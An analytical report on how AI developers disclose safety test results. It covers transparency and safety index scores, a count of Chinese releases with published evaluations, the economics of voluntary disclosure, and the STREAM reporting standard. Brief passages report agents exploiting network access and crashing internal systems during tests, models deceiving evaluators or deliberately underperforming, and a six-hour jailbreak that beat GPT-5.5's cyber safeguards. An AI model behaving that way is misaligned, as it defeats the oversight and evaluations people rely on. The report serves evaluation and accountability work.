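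IBM received 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the three editions so far. DeepSeek received 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, shared last place with 14. The average was 41, down 17 points from 2024 but 4 points above the first edition in 2023. Of the nine companies that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, IBM and Writer improved and the other seven fell. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than 10 each.

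The team also made the test harder in 2025 by adding indicators and raising the standard for several others. That could explain losses of a few points, but Mistral and Meta fell much further than other companies facing the same test. Mistral may have lost some points because it submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, though Anthropic also stopped submitting one and lost fewer than 10 points. Meta submitted a report and still lost 29. Meta and Mistral most likely became less open, although the new indicators may have lowered some companies' scores more than others'.

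Most of the index's points have little to do with testing for dangerous capabilities, so IBM's score is not evidence that its tests are the best. Google and OpenAI publish long safety reports but received no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on indicators about how a company builds a model. Business customers probably ask for this information before they buy.

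The scores also suggest that publishing a model's weights is not a substitute for documentation. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model and study how it behaves, but they cannot learn from its weights what data DeepSeek trained it on or what the company tested before release.

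A company's ranking depends heavily on the questions used in an index. DeepSeek scored above Alibaba in the transparency index but below it in the safety index. xAI did badly in both, so its low ranking is less likely to result from one team's method.

### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

Both indexes score companies, which makes it hard to see how often models are released without safety results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted individual releases instead. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, an October 2026 Reuters story in The Indian Express, describes the findings. The firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

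SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of the 857 models, or 3.6%. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had a result available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models. That leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result the firm could count.

SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The firm counted only figures or substantive findings on harmful output, attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company had trained a model to be safe, or had evaluated it, was not enough. SemiAnalysis also did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions.

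That last rule lowers the percentage considerably. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and tests the largest, SemiAnalysis records one release with a result and seven without. Some of those seven may add little risk, as Google argued about Gemini 3 Flash. The total also includes 116 research models, as well as models from 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI's GPT-4 card set an example. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, since companies name and divide their models differently.

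Chinese companies may well be far behind American ones in publishing safety test results, but the headline figure in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) is not enough to show this, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States. American companies also release small and experimental models, and nobody has counted those in the same way. Counting only the flagship models released in both countries over the past year would be a much better test.

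According to the Reuters story, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how the firm counted. The Future of Life Institute's table is consistent with it, showing nothing on most of these risks for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Because the two teams used different methods and deadlines, their agreement is stronger evidence of a gap in disclosure than the 3.6% figure.

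### How the low-scored companies have responded

Companies with poor scores have mostly not defended themselves in detail. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports how companies reacted to the December 2025 Safety Index. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic response. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not immediately comment. Google DeepMind, which had scored better than most, said it would keep improving its safety and governance as its models advanced.

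DeepSeek has answered the charge indirectly. Arab48 reports that DeepSeek says, in a public document about how it trains its models, that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems to manage risk. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its models can produce false information. None of this counts towards SemiAnalysis's total because DeepSeek did not connect any result to a particular model.

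An open-weight developer such as Mistral could argue that the Safety Index does not suit it, and on some indicators it would be right. One indicator concerns whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, which no developer can reliably do once people have downloaded the weights. Another rewards companies for publishing the standing instructions they give a model, but whoever runs an open-weight model can write those instructions. Grading open and closed developers separately on these indicators would be fairer.

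The argument doesn't excuse the empty rows on dangerous capabilities, because a developer can run those tests before it publishes the weights, when they matter most. It also doesn't explain the absence of a safety framework. Mistral and Z.ai both promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025, but in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that neither had done so.

### Filing with regulators instead of publishing

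Chinese companies can also argue in their defence that they answer to the state. Under national rules, providers of generative AI services register their algorithms with regulators, undergo security assessments before launch and keep records of where their training data came from. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. According to Compliance Week, inspectors already collect information on training data, algorithms and safety controls.

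This arrangement is probably one reason Chinese labs publish little. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese labs as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. A company that has satisfied the regulator has little to gain from publishing more. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of the Chinese rules to consider in their assessments. In the December 2025 edition, the experts said that Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators.

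By Bovens's definition of accountability, a regulator that can question a company and fine it is a better forum than the general public. But a regulator can judge only what it asks about, and the Chinese rules deal mainly with the content that AI services produce and its effects on users. The institute found no binding national rule on the most severe risks. A draft standard in Shanghai lists weapons development, deception and self-replication among the abilities to watch for, but it requires models to be evaluated only for their ability to help with cyberattacks. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns of models that deceive evaluators or conceal what they can do. According to SemiAnalysis, the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

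Compliance Week argues that regulators could add capability tests to the existing filings without a new legal theory if they wrote standards for what triggers a review and what evidence developers must submit. That would help the regulator, but not necessarily the people around the world who download Chinese open-weight models, because they cannot read the filings.

Some information reaches the public through technical papers. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, searched papers from Chinese labs for accounts of AI agents misbehaving. Colville found descriptions of agents that exploited network access within their test environments and sometimes crashed the company's internal systems. No lab described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. China's rules require companies to report serious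 cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but, as in the United States, do not require public disclosure.

Colville also writes that Z.ai tried to publish more by posting a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had identified, all of which the company said were already public. Z.ai later removed the list from its website, where it now says that future findings will appear in the state's vulnerability databases.

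## What a missing document tells an outsider

Some companies that publish no safety results have tested their models and others have not, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. Since about 1980, economists have studied a similar problem, which is what buyers should conclude when a seller who could prove a product's quality chooses not to. They first concluded that buyers should assume the worst. Economists later found conditions under which that is too harsh, and several of them apply to AI companies.

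### Why silence can give a firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box blank or print something vague, but may not lie. A seller with seven apples would print "at least seven" rather than "at least six", because both are true and "at least seven" would fetch a higher price. Buyers can therefore take "at least six" to mean exactly six, and a blank box to mean an empty one.

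Suppose every AI company has tested its model and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer models. If no company publishes, customers assume each model has the average score of 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. The companies that remain silent now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the average falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every company except the worst has a reason to publish.

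*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything relevant.

The result rests on five main premises:

- The seller knows the product's quality, and buyers know that the seller knows.
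- The seller can prove a true claim and cannot get away with a false one.
- Publishing and checking a claim cost nothing.
- Buyers notice when a claim is missing and draw the most pessimistic conclusion.
- Buyers agree on what counts as better and will pay more for it.

If all five held, a law requiring disclosure would be unnecessary. But Dranove and Jin's survey of this research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), points out that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets. Restaurants, for example, usually didn't publish their hygiene reports until regulators required it.

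### When some firms have no results

Milgrom recognised that his model unrealistically let buyers verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a model in which buyers can't check how much data the salesman has, but did not explore it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firms' share prices. One answer is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and pass for one who has none.

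Now suppose there are 200 AI companies and only 100 have tested their models, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 as before. The other 100 have no results to publish and no way to prove that they haven't run tests. Their models are on average as good as the tested ones, so they would also average 50 if tested.

Unravelling begins as before, and the tested companies above 50 publish. That leaves 100 untested companies averaging 50 and 50 tested companies averaging 25, for an overall average of about 41.7. Tested companies between 41.7 and 50 now also publish, but this barely lowers the average because the untested companies still average 50.

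To find where the process stops, call the break point *c*. About *c* tested companies score below it, and they average *c*/2. At the break point, a company gets the same treatment whether it publishes or not, so *c* must equal the average of the silent group:

*c* = (100 × 50 + *c* × *c*/2) / (100 + *c*)

Multiplying out gives *c*² + 200*c* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is *c* = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Tested companies above 41 publish, and the other 41 stay silent, so readers can't tell them from the 100 that never tested. Readers who rate every silent company 41 overrate the ones hiding their results, which average about 21, and underrate the untested ones.

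The break point depends on how common testing is. If *s* is the square root of the untested share, the break falls at 100 × *s*/(1 + *s*), and the chance that a silent company is hiding a result is 1 − *s*:

| Share of companies that have tested | Tested companies publish above | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

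A missing report is therefore weak evidence of bad results when few companies in the industry test their models, but strong evidence when almost all do. It is also stronger evidence when outsiders know that the company in question has tested. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, so a lack of results could not explain the missing report. One case proves little, and the delay may have been routine, but the later cyber alert showed that outsiders were right to suspect the report contained some bad news.

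A company's test results can also be inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test sometimes gives no clear answer. The seller announces high quality but stays silent when the test shows low quality or is inconclusive, so buyers cannot tell which of the two happened. Safety tests of AI models often leave room for judgement, so companies could still hide bad results this way even if all of them ran tests.

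### How well the premises fit AI

Grossman limited the argument to claims that a third party can easily check, such as the number of oranges in a box, and excluded claims that a product will "make the buyer happy". System cards contain both kinds. Outsiders can often rerun a public benchmark, but they cannot easily check a company's judgement that its safeguards make a model safe enough. They also can't repeat tests on a helpful-only model that the company doesn't share. A careful company therefore gains less from publishing than the theory assumes, because a careless one can make similar claims.

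Open-weight models are easier to check. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong) describes an evaluation of DeepSeek's models by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Results like these can change what a company chooses to publish. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) models investors who learn bad news on their own. Managers may respond by releasing information they had withheld, to show that matters are not as bad as investors fear.

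Readers are a bigger problem for the theory. Dranove and Jin note that buyers may ignore the information, misunderstand it, or draw naive conclusions when it is missing. Hospital patients, for example, may keep believing that their hospital is above average. Few chatbot users are likely to read a system card, and even fewer will notice when there isn't one. Large business customers and regulators are more attentive.

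Even a well-informed customer may not care much about these risks. If a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought the product. A customer who wants good code at a low price has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists. This breaks the link between safety and price that drives unravelling, even if everyone reads the cards.

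Publishing also has drawbacks, including staff time, delay and help to competitors. Suppose that every company has tested, and that these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 10 points. A company publishes only if its score minus 10 beats the average score of the silent companies, so only those scoring above 20 publish. If the drawbacks are equivalent to 50 points, nobody publishes. However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that unravelling can still occur when the drawbacks are too small to outweigh the benefit of disclosure. Writing up tests that a company has already run is cheap compared with training a leading model, so the direct expense cannot explain much of the silence from large developers.

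Some results may be too dangerous to publish, such as the exact step in making a pathogen at which a model proved useful, and the White House commitments allowed for this. But a company can withhold those details and still publish which risks it tested for, who did the testing and how dangerous it judged the model to be. It can usually also publish a finding that the model gives no useful help with weapons, since this rarely reveals anything to an attacker, though the test questions may need to stay secret. A company that says its findings are too dangerous to release in any form gives outsiders a reason to worry about the model.

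The record so far does not look like unravelling. According to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Average scores also fell after 2024, partly because the test became stricter, whereas unravelling would raise them.

### Objections to reading much into silence

An outsider who finds no published tests cannot conclude that the company ran none. For example, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tested its models for severe risks without announcing it. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute this kind of secrecy to caution among the authorities in Beijing.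 If they are right, DeepSeek might have withheld good results too.

The evidence for those tests is thin, since it comes from one anonymous source and gives outsiders no results to examine. But motive matters, because a missing result is informative only if the company would have published a better one. If a company never publishes safety tests for any model, good or bad, their absence reflects its policy and reveals almost nothing about a particular model. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese releases almost never included safety results, so outsiders should draw weaker conclusions from each missing result, though they have no reason to trust the models more.

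Another objection is that detailed cards attract criticism that silent companies escape. If a card reports a rise in deception, journalists can quote the number, while a company that measures the same rise and hides it avoids the coverage. This disadvantage is real, and it is greatest for the companies that look hardest for problems. However, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers who explain their practices can earn more trust than those who provide no information.

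In the AI Safety Index, the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey also received the five highest scores. This is some evidence that silence is a bad sign, though the way the index awards credit partly guarantees that result. Specialists do criticize silent companies, but most of the audience are not specialists.

A company may also publish a test result as advertising, because it makes the model look powerful. The theory assumes that all buyers rank products in the same way, but a high score on a hacking test alarms a regulator and attracts a security firm looking for flaws in its own software. A long card is therefore not proof of a safe model, and a company with a weak model may stay silent because it has nothing impressive to report. This objection is weaker for results on deception or failed safeguards, which few customers would find attractive.

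### What an absent card justifies believing

When a model has no card, outsiders can conclude that the company has given them no safety evidence they can examine, but not that the model is dangerous or untested. Whether they can conclude more depends mostly on how likely the company is to have results and whether it would normally publish them.

A missing card is most worrying when the developer is a large company that has the staff to run tests, has published results for its earlier models and has promised to continue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written commitments to share evaluation results from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, with a commitment to publish summaries, while Google DeepMind scored 43% and had made no commitment in its framework to share results publicly. If Anthropic released a model without a card, it would break both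 its usual practice and its promise, and outsiders could reasonably suspect bad results or a rushed release. When a small developer has never published a card, outsiders can infer that it probably did little testing, but hardly anything about how its model would have scored.

In the first days after a launch, a missing card may mean that somebody is still writing it. After several months, that is much less likely. After xAI released Grok 4, its adviser said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. This gave outsiders a stronger reason for suspicion, because it ruled out the explanation that xAI had no results to publish.

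### Why a duty to say "we did not test" would help

In the example with 200 companies, 41 tested companies can hide only because the 100 untested ones can't prove that they have no results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this inability as a common theme in models where unravelling fails. If every company had to either publish its results or state that it had not tested, only companies with results to hide would stay silent, and unravelling would start again.

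The statement would also help customers. If they learn that nobody tested a model for help with biological weapons, they know to test it, restrict its use or choose another. A general claim that the company takes safety seriously gives no such guidance. The duty would work best if it applied to each type of risk separately, because a company may test thoroughly for cyberattacks and not at all for manipulation.

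However, a duty to publish every result can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that sellers may gather less information if they must reveal what they find, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. In the example, a company that tests under voluntary disclosure can publish a good score and hide a bad one, so it can expect readers to rate it 59 on average, against 41 for a company that doesn't test. If it must publish every result, it can expect only 50. A company that admits it did not test would also get 50 if readers assumed its model was average, so it would gain nothing from testing.

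Requiring developers to admit a lack of testing therefore helps only if customers, insurers or regulators hold the admission against them. They have good reason to, since a developer that never looked for a danger is unlikely to have built safeguards against it.

Companies with bad results would also be tempted to claim falsely that they had none, so the rule needs a way to catch them, such as inspections or protected whistleblowers. The form of the penalty matters too. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models sellers who must pay damages to buyers if they are caught withholding information. In the model, larger damages often lead to less disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price this way.

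## What a report on dangerous capabilities should contain

A company that publishes its test results may still leave readers unable to judge them. A score of 40% on a biology test could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how hard the questions were, which version of the model answered them and how well human experts did.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what such reports should include in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM is short for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't cover red teaming or uplift trials. The team revised its drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

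| Group | Criteria | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat behind the test, the results that would show a dangerous ability or its absence, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The versions tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to bring out the model's full ability |
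| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human participants did and under what conditions, or the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

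Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so a single test normally has to meet at most 23. For example, three apply only when people mark the answers, and three only when a model does. A report earns half a point on a criterion if it gives the minimum information, and a full point if it also gives most of the remaining detail.

STREAM gives no credit for information published elsewhere. If a company uses a public benchmark whose original paper gives human scores, the company's report must repeat them. This spares readers a search and makes it harder for a company to change a test without anyone noticing. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report lets readers see its flaws. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

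The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to meet duties under the EU's AI Act, sets requirements for the tests themselves. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code promise evaluations with three qualities:

- Internal validity: the score reflects the ability that the testers wanted to measure, rather than a software bug or a leaked answer key.
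- External validity: the result carries over to conditions outside the test.
- Reproducibility: other people who repeat the test get the same result.

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) earlier proposed these qualities, along with portability, for evaluations in the EU. A test may have one without the others. For instance, a multiple-choice quiz can measure knowledge of virology accurately and still be a poor predictor of whether the model could guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure.

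### How three published reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently graded most tests, the three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object.

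The o3 report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. These counts include partial credit and weight every criterion equally. The graders were not neutral, since McCaslin and Righetti had helped write the standard. All three reports appeared before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available.

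None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. However, 16 of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, so each company could improve a lot by copying its rivals. On the same virology test, for example, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

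### The threat and the test

A report should describe the threat it is testing for, because otherwise readers can't tell which danger a low score rules out. The description should cover who might misuse the model, what they would try to make, and which of the model's abilities would help them. In STREAM's sample report, the threat is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to produce a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so it is relevant to test whether the model gives PhD-level advice on it. The same test would be much less useful for judging how far the model could help experts in a state weapons programme.

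The report should then describe the test, because seemingly small choices can change the result. For example, OpenAI used the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a non-profit that develops biological tests for AI, wrote to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. In SecureBio's recommended version, which is harder because the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden this improvement, so readers of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so the choice was not careless, but a note about the easier format would have helped.

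The number of questions matters because a score on 20 questions is much less precise than one on 300. A company that runs only part of a test should also explain which part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company used 34 of the 40 challenges in a cyberattack benchmark because of technical difficulties with the rest. Silently dropping the six hardest tasks would make a model look more dangerous than the full test would, and dropping the six easiest would make it look safer.

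An example question shows what kind of ability a test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

For written answers, the report should also explain how they were marked. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from models in their own family and marked them more generously. Naming the grading model and comparing some of its marks with those of human experts would let readers judge how much this bias affects the results.

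### The version tested

Developers often test a model while they are still training it. If the released version had more training, the results may understate its abilities. Under STREAM, a company that tested only an earlier version should estimate how much the released one differs.

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI disclosed that SecureBio had tested two pre-release checkpoints between April 2 and 9, 2026, two weeks before the launch, and that they differed slightly from the released model. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. xAI has been less consistent about disclosing which version it tested. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported tests on a near-final checkpoint, but its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published two months later, did not specify the version. For Grok 4.5, xAI stated that results came from the final version unless otherwise noted.

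Sometimes a company relies on the results of a different model, as Google did for Gemini 3 Flash. The EU Code allows this only if the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Including both models' scores in the report would let readers check the company's argument.

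### Elicitation and refusals

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out. Under STREAM, a company should list the prompts, tools, repeated tries, supporting software and fine-tuning it used. For full credit, it should also list the limits on time and computing power.

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its reported success rate. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI measured performance on one set of hacking challenges by whether the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and on another by its success in a single attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success each time would score 10% on the single-attempt measure and 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, on the 12-attempt measure. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one to an attacker who gets only one chance.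 Readers can't tell which measure a percentage refers to unless the report states the number of attempts.

OpenAI wrote in the card that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting, longer runs or fine-tuning might reveal more capability. This warning is useful but too general to show how far the model's real capability might exceed its scores. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested GPT-5.5 before release, was more specific. It allowed up to 50 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt on its shorter cyber tasks and found that performance was still improving at that limit.

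Signatories of the EU Code promise at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation. Their testing must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools the model will have in ordinary use, and it must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reports with this part of the Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records that Anthropic used flexible token limits in cyber tests and reported success within five tries in some tests on weapons.

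Refusals can also lower a score, so companies need results from a helpful-only model or another way to account for them. On one multiple-choice test, OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's original score alongside its score with every refusal counted as correct. The second figure is an upper limit, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. But McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that removed refusals had damaged its abilities. Reporting results both with and without safeguards protects against either error.

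### The human baseline

Comparing a model's scores with people's scores shows what they mean in practice. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

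If a company compares each model only with its predecessor, a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous ability without any one of them seeming alarming. Comparing each model with a fixed group of people avoids this problem. Human tests can be expensive or legally difficult, and STREAM allows a company without them to explain why and offer another reference point, such as a threshold that outside experts agreed on.

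The report also needs to describe the participants, including their qualifications, the time and tools they had, and their incentives to do well. Tired or poorly paid experts will score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. The report should state which expert score "above expert level" refers to, because a model that beats the median expert may still fall well short of the 80th percentile. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI used the median expert on one biological test, a "consensus" expert score on two others, and the 80th percentile on a fourth.

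### A worked example of uncertainty

The fourth of those tests, TroubleshootingBench, measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures that aren't available online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves and created three questions about each that describe a realistic error and the failed result. OpenAI gave the test to 12 independent experts with PhDs and used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold".

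The text of the card gives no score for GPT-5.5, which appears only in a chart. Suppose that some model scores 40%. It has answered about 62 of the 156 questions correctly, five or six more than the 80th-percentile expert. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 156) ≈ 0.039

and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times this, or roughly 32% to 48%. This interval contains 36.4%, so the result doesn't show that the model is better than the expert.

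The questions are probably not independent, because a model that understands a protocol is likely to do well on all three questions about it. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (3 − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between answers on the same protocol. The card doesn't give *r*, but the effect is easy to calculate:

| Correlation (*r*) | Equivalent number of independent questions | 95% interval for a score of 40% |
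|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 32% to 48% |
| 0.25 | 104 | 31% to 49% |
| 0.5 | 78 | 29% to 51% |
| 1 | 52 | 27% to 53% |

The expert score is also uncertain, because with 12 participants the 80th percentile depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best. If OpenAI had drawn its experts at random from a large population, there would be about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that none came from the top fifth of that population.

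These intervals treat the 156 questions as a sample of the many that OpenAI could have asked. But the experts and the model answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores. Comparing their scores question by question could give a narrower interval for the difference, but the card doesn't include the individual results needed to do this.

Uncertainty matters most when a company wants to rule out a danger. A score of 40% doesn't prove that the model is better than the expert, but it isn't evidence that the model is worse either. Even if the questions were independent and the expert score were exact, the model would have to score about 29% or less for the whole interval to fall below the expert's 36.4%, and about 44% or more for the whole interval to lie above it. If the score falls between those values, the company should do more testing rather than offer reassurance.

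A report should also state what its margins of error measure. In a report on an unreleased OpenAI model, SecureBio gave a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% on the 322 questions of its virology test. A margin that reflected the limited number of questions would be about 5 points. The smaller figure probably measures how much the score varied when SecureBio repeated the same test, which is useful but doesn't show how much the score might change with a different set of questions.

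The UK institute's results for GPT-5.5 have much wider margins. On expert-level cyber tasks, the model scored 90.5% ± 12.9%, against 71.4% ± 19.8% for GPT-5.4. The card doesn't give the number of tasks, but the percentages fit scores of 19 and 15 out of 21. The institute judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model on these tasks but added that its lead was within the margin of error.

### Thresholds and decisions

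A company that decides what counts as dangerous after seeing the results can choose a threshold that suits its launch. STREAM therefore calls for a statement of which scores would indicate a dangerous ability, which would rule it out, and whether the company set these ranges in advance. The strongest evidence that it did is a plan it published or gave to an outside body before testing.

A threshold set in advance can still be a bad one. Before testing GPT-5.5's knowledge of biochemistry, OpenAI decided that a rise of 30 percentage points over the previous model's score would call for further investigation. The score rose only from 31.0% to 32.3%, but reaching the threshold would have required almost doubling the previous model's score. Under the same rule, a company could release several models in a row, each scoring 20 points higher than the last, without triggering an investigation. Readers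 can see this weakness only because OpenAI published the threshold.

The report should also connect the scores to a decision. The cyber section of the GPT-5.5 card does this fairly well. OpenAI has two levels of concern, "High" and "Critical", and a model is Critical if, for example, it can develop working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. In one test, GPT-5.5 spent days searching widely used software for flaws and found some promising ones, but it did not turn them into a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence that the model was High but not Critical. Outsiders can see this reasoning and may disagree with it, for instance because a skilled human could finish what the model started. For biological risks, OpenAI applied its High safeguards without similarly explaining in the card why the model was below Critical.

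STREAM also calls for companies to report which results would have changed their minds. If a company can't name any, its tests had little influence on the release decision. The EU Code similarly requires companies to list the conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

A report should also describe internal disagreements and time pressure. In STREAM's invented sample report, three of eight safety staff object to the risk rating, and the report describes how outside reviewers and senior managers dealt with their objections. Companies may be reluctant to publish this, but if a report shows only agreement, readers may not learn how close a decision was. If it also omits dates, they may not learn that staff had only a few days to study the results. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

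Finally, the company should forecast how the model's abilities may grow as people find better ways to use it. STREAM sets the forecast period at three to six months for most models and 12 to 24 months for open-weight ones, which developers can't withdraw after release.

### Tests of the safeguards

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways to show that a model is safe. A company can show that the model lacks dangerous abilities, or that safeguards prevent people from using them. Once a company accepts that its model may help with biological weapons, its case depends on the safeguards, so a report that covers only abilities leaves out the main evidence.

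STREAM covers the safeguards that were active during capability tests but has no separate criteria for how well they resist attack. The EU Code fills part of this gap. Its signatories promise to test their safeguards against attempts to get around them, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and to test more thoroughly when the release decision depends on those safeguards.

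A useful report would describe how skilled the attackers were, how long they had, what they obtained, and whether they attacked the version that the company released. OpenAI disclosed that experts at the UK institute developed a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Readers learn that the launch safeguards had blocked the attacks OpenAI knew about, but not whether the institute could have found a new one.

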